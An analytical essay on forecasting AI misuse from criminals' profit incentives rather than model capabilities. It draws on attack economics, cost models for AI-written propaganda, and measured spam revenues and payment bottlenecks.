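# Forecasting AI misuse from monetization incentives rather than capabilities

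## Two ways to predict how AI will be misused

AI image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, came into wide public use in 2022. Much of the early research on their misuse dealt with political deception, such as fake pictures meant to sway an election. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) found 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. Many of the people running these Pages seemed to be after money or followers. The researchers inferred these motives from the Pages' activity and did not interview anyone who ran one.

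To forecast AI misuse, developers mostly test what a model can do, while other researchers ask which abuses would reward the people who commit them. A forecaster who considers what an image generator can do will soon think of election fakes, because the program makes them easily, while one who considers what would make money is more likely to think of spam.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group in ways that harm, deceive or defraud others, or that break the rules of the service they exploit. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar definition to study reported cases and excluded accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a fact. Low-effort AI content, popularly called AI slop, is a borderline case. It consists of text, images, audio and video that people mass-produce with AI mainly to attract attention, and much of it is within the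 rules. For example, Facebook's 2026 scheme for recruiting established creators accepts AI-generated material as long as it is original to the creator, according to The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month*. Slop becomes misuse when people use it to defraud others, such as by posting AI pictures of log cabins that don't exist and taking deposits on them.

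A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or how much it helps a person do something harmful, and developers usually run it before release. A cybersecurity evaluation might require the model to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that developers base major release decisions on risk assessments, and that a system able to substantially help people mount cyberattacks may count as an unacceptable risk. Forecasters have little other evidence about the most serious dangers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on catastrophic risks as coming mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessment, with limited real-world exposure.

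Incentive-based forecasting means predicting misuse from what each abuse would earn and cost its perpetrators. It is also called demand-side forecasting, because it starts from would-be abusers' demand for tools. The idea dates back to at least 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's text generator GPT-3, listed "external incentive structures" as one of three factors in misuse, along with the possible applications and the people who might attempt them. The same passage expressed the capability view by warning that the potential for misuse grows as machine-written text improves.

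The two approaches can overlap. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes a capability evaluation that scores a model by how much it reduces an attacker's costs. Most tests don't measure those costs, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that a good score on them shows only that a model could do the job. Whether criminals adopt the model also depends on how much money it saves them, how many more victims they can reach, how easy it is to use and whether it evades existing defences.

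### How online abuse earns money

The oldest arrangement is advertising. A content farm publishes a lot of cheap material, and an advertising network pays the owner according to how many people see or click the ads around it. Social media platforms now also pay creators directly. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) reports that Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion for photos and text posts as well as video in 2025, up 35% from the year before.

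The money per view is small. Journalists have reported that TikTok pays between $0.50 and $1 per 1,000 views, and *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) used that range to estimate what pro-China influencers earn there. If every view qualifies for payment, a video with a million views brings in:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.50 to $1.00 = $500 to $1,000

TikTok pays only accounts with more than 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past thirty days. An account that barely meets these thresholds would make $50 to $100 a month. The median influencer in the study made roughly $400 to $800, while the top one made $62,000 to $125,000. Because earnings are so uneven, someone who can make videos almost for free has good reason to make many and hope that one becomes popular.

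Streaming services pay musicians royalties based on how often listeners play their songs, and bots can generate those plays. According to prosecutors in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Michael Smith of North Carolina bought hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs, uploaded them to Spotify, Apple Music and other services, and had automated accounts play them billions of times. In a 2017 email quoted by prosecutors and described in Popular Science's *Man with AI song catalog ‘defrauds’ streaming services of $10 million*, Smith calculated that 1,040 bots, each playing about 636 songs a day at half a cent a play, would bring in $3,307.20 a day. That comes to about $8.4 million over seven years. He actually made more than $8 million, according to Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*. The court sentenced him to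 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

In affiliate sales, a shop pays a commission to whoever sent it a customer, so a website of fake product reviews can earn money without stocking anything. Views alone earn no commission, so the site's income depends on its conversion rate, the share of people reached who go on to buy.

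Conversion matters even more in direct fraud, where the victim pays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scammers using cloned voices and faked video to trick company executives into transferring millions, and other people into sending small amounts to someone they thought was a relative in need.

Some abusers make their money from other abusers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how the makers of hacking tools found that their customers could not use them, began selling help, and eventually rented out the tool and the help together as a service. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* traces strange AI pictures on Facebook to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, who learn the method from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram. The seller of a guide gets paid whether or not the buyer makes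 any money, so a busy market in tools and guides shows that many people hope to profit, but not how many do.

What an abuser needs from AI depends partly on who pays. Advertisers and platforms that pay per view are paying for attention, so a picture can earn money even if half the commenters know it is fake. A fraudster has to convince someone with money and then collect it.

### What counts as an incentive

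People misuse AI for money, for attention or status, and for political or personal ends, and a forecaster has to distinguish these motives. Every abuser wants something, so if any want counts as an incentive, the claim that misuse follows incentives is true by definition and predicts nothing. The version worth testing is mainly about money, and includes attention and status where someone can observe them.

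*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models an attacker who wants as much money as possible, on the grounds that this is the more typical case. It sets aside other motives, such as curiosity, which drove early internet attacks such as the Morris worm, a self-copying program, and ideology, which drove the hackers who in 1996 rewrote the US Justice Department's website to read "Department of Injustice". It also sets aside attackers who want to disrupt a service, steal trade secrets or serve a government.

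Attention is harder to classify. A large following can often make money later, since its owner can sell advertising, collect payouts or sell the account. But some of the appeal isn't financial. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to hacking forums value the friendships and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge.

The content doesn't reveal the motive either. DiResta and Goldstein point out that the teenagers in North Macedonia who spread false political news during the 2016 US election were collecting advertising revenue. The pro-China influencers on TikTok might believe what they post, or might post it because it gets views, and the estimates of their income are consistent with both explanations.

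Fake nude images can involve two different motives. Marchal and colleagues found people selling "undressing" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one, and pupils using AI nudes to bully classmates. The sellers want money, but the bullies earn nothing and may even pay for the service. Earnings alone can therefore explain why somebody built the app, but not why anyone wanted to use it on a classmate.

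### Abusers, platforms and developers

"Follow the money" can also mean predicting risks from how AI companies make a profit. In *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is*, O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024) argue that experts are bad at predicting where technology will go, but that risks are generally knowable in advance when they come from a conflict between how a company profits from its AI model and society's interests. Their main example is Amazon, where they found that the most-clicked advertised products were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon disputes these conclusions and says they overstate limited data.

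The reasoning resembles incentive-based forecasting, and O'Reilly and colleagues also warn against studying a model's capabilities apart from the economy around it. But they study the firm that builds or runs the system. A shop's profit motive helps to predict that it will fill its search results with advertisements, which may harm its customers, but not what a spammer in another country will do with an image generator.

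Developers' incentives may still affect which misuse gets studied. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and found that company research increasingly concentrates on training models to behave and testing them before release. They argue that the firms best placed to see what goes wrong after release have financial and reputational reasons to play it down. They add that companies' risk disclosures focus almost entirely on malicious users and leave out profit-driven commercial uses that may do as much harm. Their count of papers establishes the trend in research, but the motive is their interpretation, since a firm deciding whether to release a model would test it first anyway.

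Platforms stand between the developer and the abuser because they set the payouts. Their interests are mixed. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) observes that the big social media companies fund slop through their creator programmes and are building their own AI creation tools, yet YouTube's chief executive has named managing slop as a priority for 2026. The abuser's income depends on how a platform resolves that conflict. In the Philippines, Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program*, found at least five Facebook pages that still had active monetization status after fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged them for disinformation. Meta's incentives might explain why those pages stayed eligible, but explaining what the owners chose to post once they could be paid for it requires looking at the owners' incentives.

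### What each approach predicts

Feasibility is necessary for misuse on both views. Nobody can defraud a family with a cloned voice until voice cloning works, however profitable the fraud would be. The views differ on which feasible abuses people will commit, and when.

If incentives drive misuse, it should be most common where it pays most. It should appear first among people who already have a way to collect the money, such as spammers with advertising accounts, and shift when a platform changes what it pays for. Abuses that are easy but earn nothing should stay rare. If capabilities drive misuse, it should rise soon after each new ability arrives, regardless of how much it pays, and testing a model before release should give good warning of how it will be misused.

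A jump in misuse after a new model comes out does not settle the matter, because better models also make abuse cheaper. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) assumes that attackers act only when they expect to come out ahead, which is the incentive view, and still concludes that AI will increase attacks by lowering their cost and raising their success rate. Other events are more telling:

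| Event | If incentives lead | If capability leads |
|---|---|---|
| A new model makes a profitable abuse cheaper | Misuse rises | Misuse rises |
| A new model makes an unprofitable abuse easy | Little change | Misuse rises soon after |
| A platform changes its payouts while the models stay the same | Misuse moves | Little change |

Even a clear prediction can be hard to check. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for the surge in phishing that one would naively expect. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's count rose gradually until March of that year and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the work of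 writing emails was probably not what had been limiting phishing. They allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tool, in which case the increase would come later. These data are evidence against a quick effect from the new capability but little evidence about a slow one, so a capability forecast needs a date, just as an incentive forecast needs a named motive.

These predictions are about how often an abuse happens. An attack that earns nothing could be extremely rare and still do more damage than all the AI slop on Facebook, so a low forecast of frequency is no reason to skip the capability test.

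Some misuse is also hard to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systematic data on AI-enabled crime remain limited and that victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. A comparison of recorded cases will tend to make blackmail with fake nudes look rarer than it is, because it happens in private, while slop is public and easy to count.

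## Economic theory: why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users ignore some security precautions, yet only a small fraction seem to come to harm in any year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this is because a criminal who attacks many people at once has to make a profit on average, counting the attempts that fail. If attackers always found the weakest point in a system and got in there, as security engineers often assume, careless people would be losing their savings all the time.

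Their example is a password based on the name of the user's dog. A criminal who learned dogs' names might occasionally get into a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so a criminal who tried it would go bankrupt despite a few successes.

Criminals are also too few to try every attack on everyone. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* points out that even if there were two million of them, there would be 1,000 internet users for each one. They have to choose whom to attack, get in, and turn what they find into money, and the average gain has to cover the cost of all three steps. Herley argues that these costs matter, though people often treat them as negligible. If an attack cost nothing, criminals would run it against everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is.

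### Scalable and targeted attacks

A scalable attack is one whose cost hardly rises with the number of people targeted. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, Herley's condition is:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

For some attacks, such as mass phishing emails and self-spreading viruses, attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley on how a criminal should use such an attack: "you attack everyone as often as possible."

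A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of victims. The dog's-name attack is targeted, and so is finding out where someone went to school to answer a security question. Most kinds of attack are targeted, because a single manual step per victim is enough to make the work grow this way. People see mostly scalable attacks only because each one reaches so many of them. But sending millions of copies of an email also alerts defenders, as well as rival criminals who can copy the idea.

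Targeted attackers reach few people, so they need more money from each. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that targeting works only where value is visible to outsiders and concentrated among a few people, as wealth and fame are. Targeted attackers do best to ignore everyone else, which would explain why most people never experience most attacks.

### Finding people who will pay

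Rich people are not necessarily good targets, since the attacker has to be able to get the money out. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a person viable if attacking them yields a net profit, and works out what happens when viable people are rare. Let d be the share of the population who are viable, G the net gain from attacking one of them, and C the cost of attacking someone who turns out not to be. Attacking everyone pays only if:

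d > C ÷ (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, attacking everyone is profitable only when the gain from each viable target is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attack. Otherwise the attacker must pick targets and will sometimes pick badly. Herley calls a person who is attacked but yields nothing a false positive.

Suppose an attacker who compares a viable person with a non-viable one can tell which is which 90% of the time, and that a success earns nine times what a failure costs. If one person in ten is viable, an attacker following the most profitable plan succeeds against 81.8% of the viable people, or about 8.2% of the population. If one in a hundred is viable and nothing else changes, the attacker succeeds against 34% of them, or 0.34% of the population. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold, because more of the viable people are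 too hard to tell apart from everyone else to be worth attacking.

The number of victims falls more steeply as viable people become rarer. When the gain is 100 times the cost, a tenfold drop in viable people, from one in 100,000 to one in a million, reduces the number of victims about 1,000-fold. An attacker could avoid this by getting much better at choosing targets, but would need to learn from many past victims, whom the attacker can't find.

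Many small opportunities are also worth less to a criminal than a single large one. In Herley's example, an attacker catches 34% of the viable targets when one attack works on all of them. If the same people fall into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack, the attacker catches less than 2%. Someone testing an AI model could therefore list many abuses that it makes possible, but criminals might find few of them worth the trouble.

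Herley uses the model to explain why scammers who offer strangers a share of a hidden fortune so often mention Nigeria, even though the country is notorious for the scam. Of the emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who answer takes time. An absurd story puts off people who would reply, become suspicious and never pay. A more believable email would bring more replies, including some from people who would pay, but Herley argues that the time spent on everyone else would leave the scammer with less profit.

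The collection of emails fits this explanation, but Herley didn't compare what believable and absurd letters earn. Scammers may instead be copying each other, since Hughes and colleagues note that most cybercrime uses ready-made material that circulates online, including fraud scripts. AI offers a way to test the two explanations. If a chatbot can handle the correspondence for almost nothing, a scammer has little reason to put doubters off. So if Herley's explanation is right, scammers who automate their replies should send more believable letters than those who type their own.

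### A formula for expected profit

The arguments so far fit into one formula:

Expected profit = (people reached × conversion rate × value per victim × share cashed out) − fixed costs − (cost per person × people reached)

People reached are those who receive the message or see the content. The conversion rate is the share of them who do what the abuser wants, such as paying or typing in a password. Value per victim is what the abuser would get if everything went through, such as a bank balance, and the share cashed out is the fraction of that the abuser can eventually spend. Fixed costs, such as building a fake website, don't depend on how many people the abuser reaches. The cost per person is the average, over everyone reached, of all costs that rise with that number, including time spent on replies. For a content farm, the "victims" are viewers, and the value of each is the payment per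 view.

A thief with a stolen bank password still has to cash out, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore need money mules, people who accept a transfer and send the money on in a form that the bank can't take back. A mule can be used for only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords, which would explain why criminals reportedly offer stolen login details for fractions of a penny per dollar.

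If AI cut the cost of writing by 90%, how much that helped an abuser would depend on what had been limiting the abuse, as two invented cases illustrate. In one, a fraudster writes a separate letter to each of 10,000 people, at $2 a letter. In the other, a gang sends the same phishing email to a million people but has only enough money mules to empty 20 bank accounts.

| | Tailored letters | Stolen bank passwords |
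|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversion rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Value per victim | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Share cashed out | 80% | 2% |
| Income | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of writing | $20,000 | $500 |
| Other fixed costs | $1,000 | $9,500 |
| Other per-person costs | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit | −$10,000 | $8,000 |
| Profit if writing costs 90% less | $8,000 | $8,450 |

When the cost of writing and sending each letter falls from $2.10 to 30 cents, the fraudster's loss of $10,000 becomes a profit of $8,000. Each extra letter still brings in $1.20 on average, so it now pays to write to more people. Writing to 100,000 people would make a profit of about $89,000 if the conversion rate stayed the same.

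The gang makes only $450 more, because it was writing just one email. Sending another million copies would bring in another 1,000 passwords, but the mules could still empty only 20 accounts, so the gang would spend $2,000 on sending and earn nothing more. A more persuasive email wouldn't raise its income either. An AI system that recruited mules could make the gang much richer, even if it wrote badly.

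### How a criminal technology grows

The formula describes one campaign at one time. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, look at how a type of crime develops, and treat online criminals as entrepreneurs who have to start a business and make it grow. Hughes and colleagues summarise the account in six stages. Herley's description of password theft fits them roughly like this:

1. Preconditions: people have to be banking online.
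2. Barriers to entry: a beginner needs certain skills or resources, such as a fake bank page.
3. Pathways to scale: mass email lets the thief reach millions of people.
4. Bottlenecks: the thief runs short of mules.
5. Absent or frustrated defenders: theft spreads further where banks are slow to notice and reverse the transfers.
6. Saturation: thieves compete for the same victims and mules until there is no room for growth.

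AI could matter at any of these stages, with different results. A model that builds fake bank pages removes a barrier to entry, so more beginners can join. They would then compete for the same mules, and each thief might earn less.

Criminals also find it hard to pay for experiments. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare cybercrime to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall", since a gang can't raise venture capital and has to fund new methods from its own profits. Herley calculates that if an attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a criminal with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a single victim, even if the successes are valuable enough to make the attack profitable in the long run.

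Hughes and colleagues conclude that most criminal innovations fail before they grow and that the rest mature slowly. They therefore consider laboratory demonstrations of AI-assisted crime a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. Their example is Rowhammer, a technique for corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. Researchers have shown that it works, but criminals hardly use it. A new tool can also cost more than the old scripts it would replace.

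In *Economics*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson observes that patterns of cybercrime stayed remarkably stable through the 2010s, even though phones replaced laptops and social life moved onto social networks. This is some evidence that new technology doesn't change crime by itself. But phones and social networks mainly changed where criminals found their victims. Generative AI can do some of the criminals' work, so it could affect their costs more directly.

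### What a language model saves a propagandist

Researchers can estimate some of these costs before an abuse becomes common. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) did so for propagandists who pay people to write social media posts. Job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations suggested that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post written by a person cost 44 cents on average, compared with about a cent for one written by a language model.

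Full automation would obviously be cheaper, but Musser thought that most campaigns would still need people to check the posts. In the model, therefore, the writer becomes a reviewer, who asks the AI for posts and approves or rejects them. Using AI is cheaper if:

(w ÷ αL + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so a human-written post costs w ÷ L. α is how many times faster it is to generate and review a post than to write one, IC is the cost of running the model per post, and p is the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use. Dividing by p accounts for the time and money spent on rejected posts.

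Suppose reviewing is four times as fast as writing. Each AI post then costs 1 cent to generate and 11 cents to review, or 12 cents in all. If three-quarters are usable, each usable post costs 16 cents. The propagandist saves 28 cents a post, or $2.8 million on ten million posts. Musser didn't know the true values, and so drew 10,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. With at least three-quarters of posts usable, savings on ten million posts averaged more than $3 million, or over two-thirds of the cost of writing them. On average, using the model broke even when about 25% of its posts were usable.

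The weakest estimate is probably α. Musser sampled it from 2 to 10, which roughly matches studies of programmers using AI coding assistants, but reviewing propaganda may be faster or slower than reviewing code.

Musser also estimated what a developer could achieve by monitoring its users and banning propagandists. Replacing each banned account would take half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, worth about $7 on average. If the developer caught one post in ten, propagandists would do better to go back to human writers. Losing the model would cost them from under $1 million to about $3.5 million over ten million posts, depending on how good it was. But if they could download another model that was 90% as good, they would switch to it, so monitoring could cost them at most $250,000. Even a very capable model can therefore provide little uplift, meaning improvement on the best tools already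 available.

These estimates cover only the writing. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more. If, for example, writing were a fifth of a campaign's budget, cutting its cost by two-thirds would reduce the total by about 13%. The model also leaves out what propagandists gain, which is usually political influence rather than money. It helps predict whether an existing operation will adopt AI, but not how many new operations will start.

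### Testing the theory

Herley's calculations usually assume an attacker who knows the odds, but real attackers can learn them only by trial and error. Herley considers one who overestimates how common viable targets are by a factor of ten and the value of a success by a factor of five, and who also overrates their own skill at choosing targets. This attacker earns about 7,000 times less than expected. Such an attacker should eventually give up, but could bother many people first, and another beginner may take their place. The theory is therefore better at predicting which abuses will last than which ones people will try.

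Herley limits the argument to attackers who want money, and not all of them do. Hackers once spent several hours getting into two of the journalist Mat Honan's accounts, then wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank accounts. Herley thinks he was almost certainly wrong, because that kind of access is so hard to turn into money. Even if Herley is right, a forecast based on profit would not have predicted the attack, because the hackers took no money from Honan.

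A more serious problem is that the theory can explain any outcome after the fact. If an attack is rare, it must have been unprofitable, and if it becomes common, the costs must have been lower than they looked. Herley admits that deciding which attacks are safe to ignore partly requires hindsight. Some of the numbers are also guesses, such as Herley's suggestion that "perhaps" one screen, printer or keyboard in 100,000 would be worth spying on from nearby.

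Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows how easily such a judgement can go wrong. In the early 2010s, Herley wrote about what criminals could take from ordinary users and ranked bank passwords as the most promising target. He mentioned ransomware briefly as another possible strategy, which would work best on people without good backups. Anderson and colleagues later used it as their example of a scam that could grow into a real problem. Ransomware victims send the money themselves, so the criminal doesn't have to empty anyone's bank account. A forecaster who had studied only the bottleneck in password theft could have missed ransomware because it avoids that bottleneck.

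Cheaper AI could also make the theory's past conclusions obsolete. Florêncio and Herley ruled out the dog's-name attack because researching a million people would cost too much. An AI agent that could read public posts and guess the names for a fraction of a cent each might make the attack profitable. Suppose a viable victim yields $2,000 before costs. If an attack costs $20 a person, attacking everyone is profitable only when more than one person in 100 is viable. At 20 cents a person, the threshold falls to one in 10,000. The economic theory therefore depends on capability evaluations, which can show whether a model can do the work and at what cost.

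To make a testable forecast, someone would have to measure the terms of the formula before the abuse spreads, say which one is holding it back, and set a date. For password theft, that means counting the passwords thieves steal and the accounts they empty, and finding out what they pay for emails, websites and mules. There would be strong evidence against the theory if experienced criminals kept expanding an abuse that measurably lost them money and brought them no attention or status, or if an abuse was clearly profitable, easy to start and well known, but nobody took it up for years.

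Prices on criminal markets could provide another test. If AI makes passwords easier to steal while mules remain scarce, the price of a stolen password should fall and the fee for a mule should rise. If thefts increased a lot without more mules or a new way of cashing out, mules weren't the bottleneck.

Defenders could also test Herley's argument about false positives with an experiment. He suggests feeding attackers fake victims who look promising but never pay. An email provider could do this by having chatbots answer the scam emails sent to a random selection of its accounts, leaving the rest alone. If Herley is right, scammers who answer by hand should lose interest in the selected accounts, even though the number of real people willing to pay hasn't changed.

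## Spam before generative AI: measured profits and payment bottlenecks

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, and in the 2000s much of it advertised Viagra and other drugs without a prescription. Spam is a scalable attack, so it can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores it, but estimates of its earnings were mostly guesswork. One IBM security specialist claimed that a single network of infected computers, called Storm, was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". A group of researchers in California then got inside Storm and measured its sales. They later traced where the money went and studied what happened when banks stopped accepting the payments.

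### 28 sales from 350 million emails

Storm was a botnet, a network of ordinary computers that criminals had infected and could control remotely. Its operators sent instructions from a few master servers through infected machines called proxies to others called workers, which sent the spam. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies. As the instructions passed through, the researchers replaced the links in the emails with links to their own copy of the pharmacy website. The workers would have sent the same amount of spam anyway, and people who clicked reached a harmless site.

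Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but got an error message when they clicked "Checkout", so the researchers never handled anyone's card details. They counted each attempt to check out as a sale. They excluded security companies' programs, which follow links in spam automatically and made most of the requests to the site. One sign of such a program was a single computer using links from several emails.

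The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that Storm told its workers to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The researchers couldn't tell how many emails reached an inbox, because they didn't know what filters people had, but they added their own test accounts to the mailing lists. About seven emails in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, about two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Since about three emails in 100,000 led to a visit, most visitors probably used providers with weaker filters or looked in their spam folders.

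Getting people to pay was harder than getting them to click. Only one pharmacy visitor in 376 tried to buy anything. Storm also sent fake electronic greeting cards to infect more computers, and about one in 12 visitors to the researchers' harmless version of the greeting-card site downloaded and ran the file. Per email sent, people ran the greeting-card file more than 50 times as often as they tried to buy from the pharmacy.

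All but one of the 28 pharmacy customers wanted male-enhancement products, and their baskets came to $2,731.88 in total. The revenue was therefore:

$2,731.88 ÷ 347.6 million emails = $7.86 per million emails

Botnet owners reportedly charged other spammers a bit under $80 to send a million emails. This campaign brought in $7.86 per million emails, which the spammer had to share with the pharmacy. If they split it evenly, the spammer would have kept $3.93, so anyone who paid the going rate to run this campaign would have lost about 95% of their money.

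Storm kept sending pharmacy spam regardless, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that its owners were advertising for themselves and didn't pay the retail price. The mailing lists fit this explanation, because the pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of addresses as the greeting cards, which only Storm's owners had reason to send. If the owners were advertising for themselves, spam could be profitable for them even if it would lose money for someone renting a botnet.

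The researchers' proxies handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaling up to the whole network gives sales of about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate, Storm would have sold about $3.5 million of drugs in a year, which is substantial revenue but far less than millions of dollars a day.

The estimate is rough because it depends on so few sales. If each purchase was an independent random event, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 19 to 40 sales, or $2.3 million to $5 million a year. The real uncertainty is larger because the 1.5% is also an estimate, some customers' cards might have failed, others might have bought again, and that month may not have been typical. Kanich and colleagues caution strongly against applying their conversion rates to any other kind of spam.

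### Inside the pharmacies' accounts

Most pharmacy spammers were affiliates, who brought in customers for a commission of 30% to 40%. The pharmacy programme ran the websites, took the payments and arranged for suppliers to ship the drugs. The owners of rival Russian programmes fell out, and hackers leaked records from both sides. *PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analysed the records of three programmes, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, covering more than $185 million in sales. The researchers had bought from all three programmes in earlier studies and found every one of their orders in the databases, which suggests the records were genuine.

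The top 10% of affiliates brought in 75% to 90% of each programme's revenue. The median affiliate earned $3,320 a year at SpamIt, which specialised in email, and $292 at GlavMed. The top five affiliates each earned more than $1 million in twelve months. So pharmacy spam could attract thousands of people even though most earned very little.

The leak also provides a partial check on the Storm estimate. After the pharmacy took its half, $3.5 million in annual sales would have left Storm's owners with $1.75 million a year. Over the almost three years that the leaked records cover, SpamIt paid Storm's operator only $169,000 for advertising its sites directly. But the operator may also have worked for other programmes or rented Storm out, so these payments don't show how much Storm earned in total.

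RX-Promotion's balance sheets for seven months of 2010 list sales of $7.8 million and a profit of 16.3%. Commissions accounted for 38% of sales, drugs and shipping for 18%, payment processing for 13%, and web domains and servers for only about 2%. During this period, the programme lost the ability to process payments for controlled drugs, and the lost sales, fines and higher commissions caused a loss in at least one month.

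### Three banks for 95% of the spam

A pharmacy that advertises through spam needs many other businesses. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed one Viagra advertisement from the email to the delivery. The Grum botnet sent the email, which linked to a website with a Russian domain name and servers in China and Brazil. The payment page was on a server in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, a package arrived from Chennai, India.

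The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 to find out which of these businesses would be hardest to replace. Their software visited the sites and sorted those selling drugs, fake luxury goods or pirated software by the affiliate programme behind them. This left 45 programmes using 69,002 domains. The researchers then tried to buy 120 items, and banks authorised 76 of the purchases. The company that issued their Visa cards told them where the money had gone.

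Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases. Levchenko and colleagues estimated that three banks served the programmes advertised in over 95% of the spam, and that Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan alone served those advertised in more than 60%. These are shares of spam rather than sales, and they assume that all of a programme's sites used the same bank, which was true of nearly every programme the researchers bought from.

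Domain registration was concentrated too, with one Russian company registering almost 40% of the domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for less than a dollar. Opening a new account for card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such a customer. The researchers kept making purchases for four months after the study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but they moved among the same few, and only one new bank appeared.

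Levchenko and colleagues concluded that cutting off payments would hurt spammers more than closing their websites would. They suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the banks that served spammers. Their conclusion was in effect a forecast from economics, and companies soon began to test a similar approach.

### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

In late 2011, owners of drug and software brands began to complain systematically about the accounts that sellers of fakes used to take card payments. An investigator would buy a fake product, and the card network would trace the payment to the seller's bank and tell the bank to act or face fines. Banks typically held back 10% of such a seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. If the bank closed the account, the seller lost time and could also forfeit this money, which sometimes exceeded $1 million.

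McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of pirated software for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then looked at what happened when they next tried to buy from the same programme, and compared these cases with accounts that had gone out of use without a complaint:

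| Next purchase after an account went out of use | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but these figures are weaker evidence that complaints put sellers out of business. Software sellers more often stopped taking payments after a complaint, though with only 16 accounts the difference could easily be chance. Pharmacies did so slightly less often.

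Other evidence from the software trade is more convincing. One large software manufacturer complained about every seller, and complained again whenever a seller found a new account. In November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," someone wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, a forum post reported that all the software programmes had closed, though a few had carried on. A Latvian bank that several of them used also failed around this time for unrelated reasons, so the complaints may not have been the only cause of the closures.

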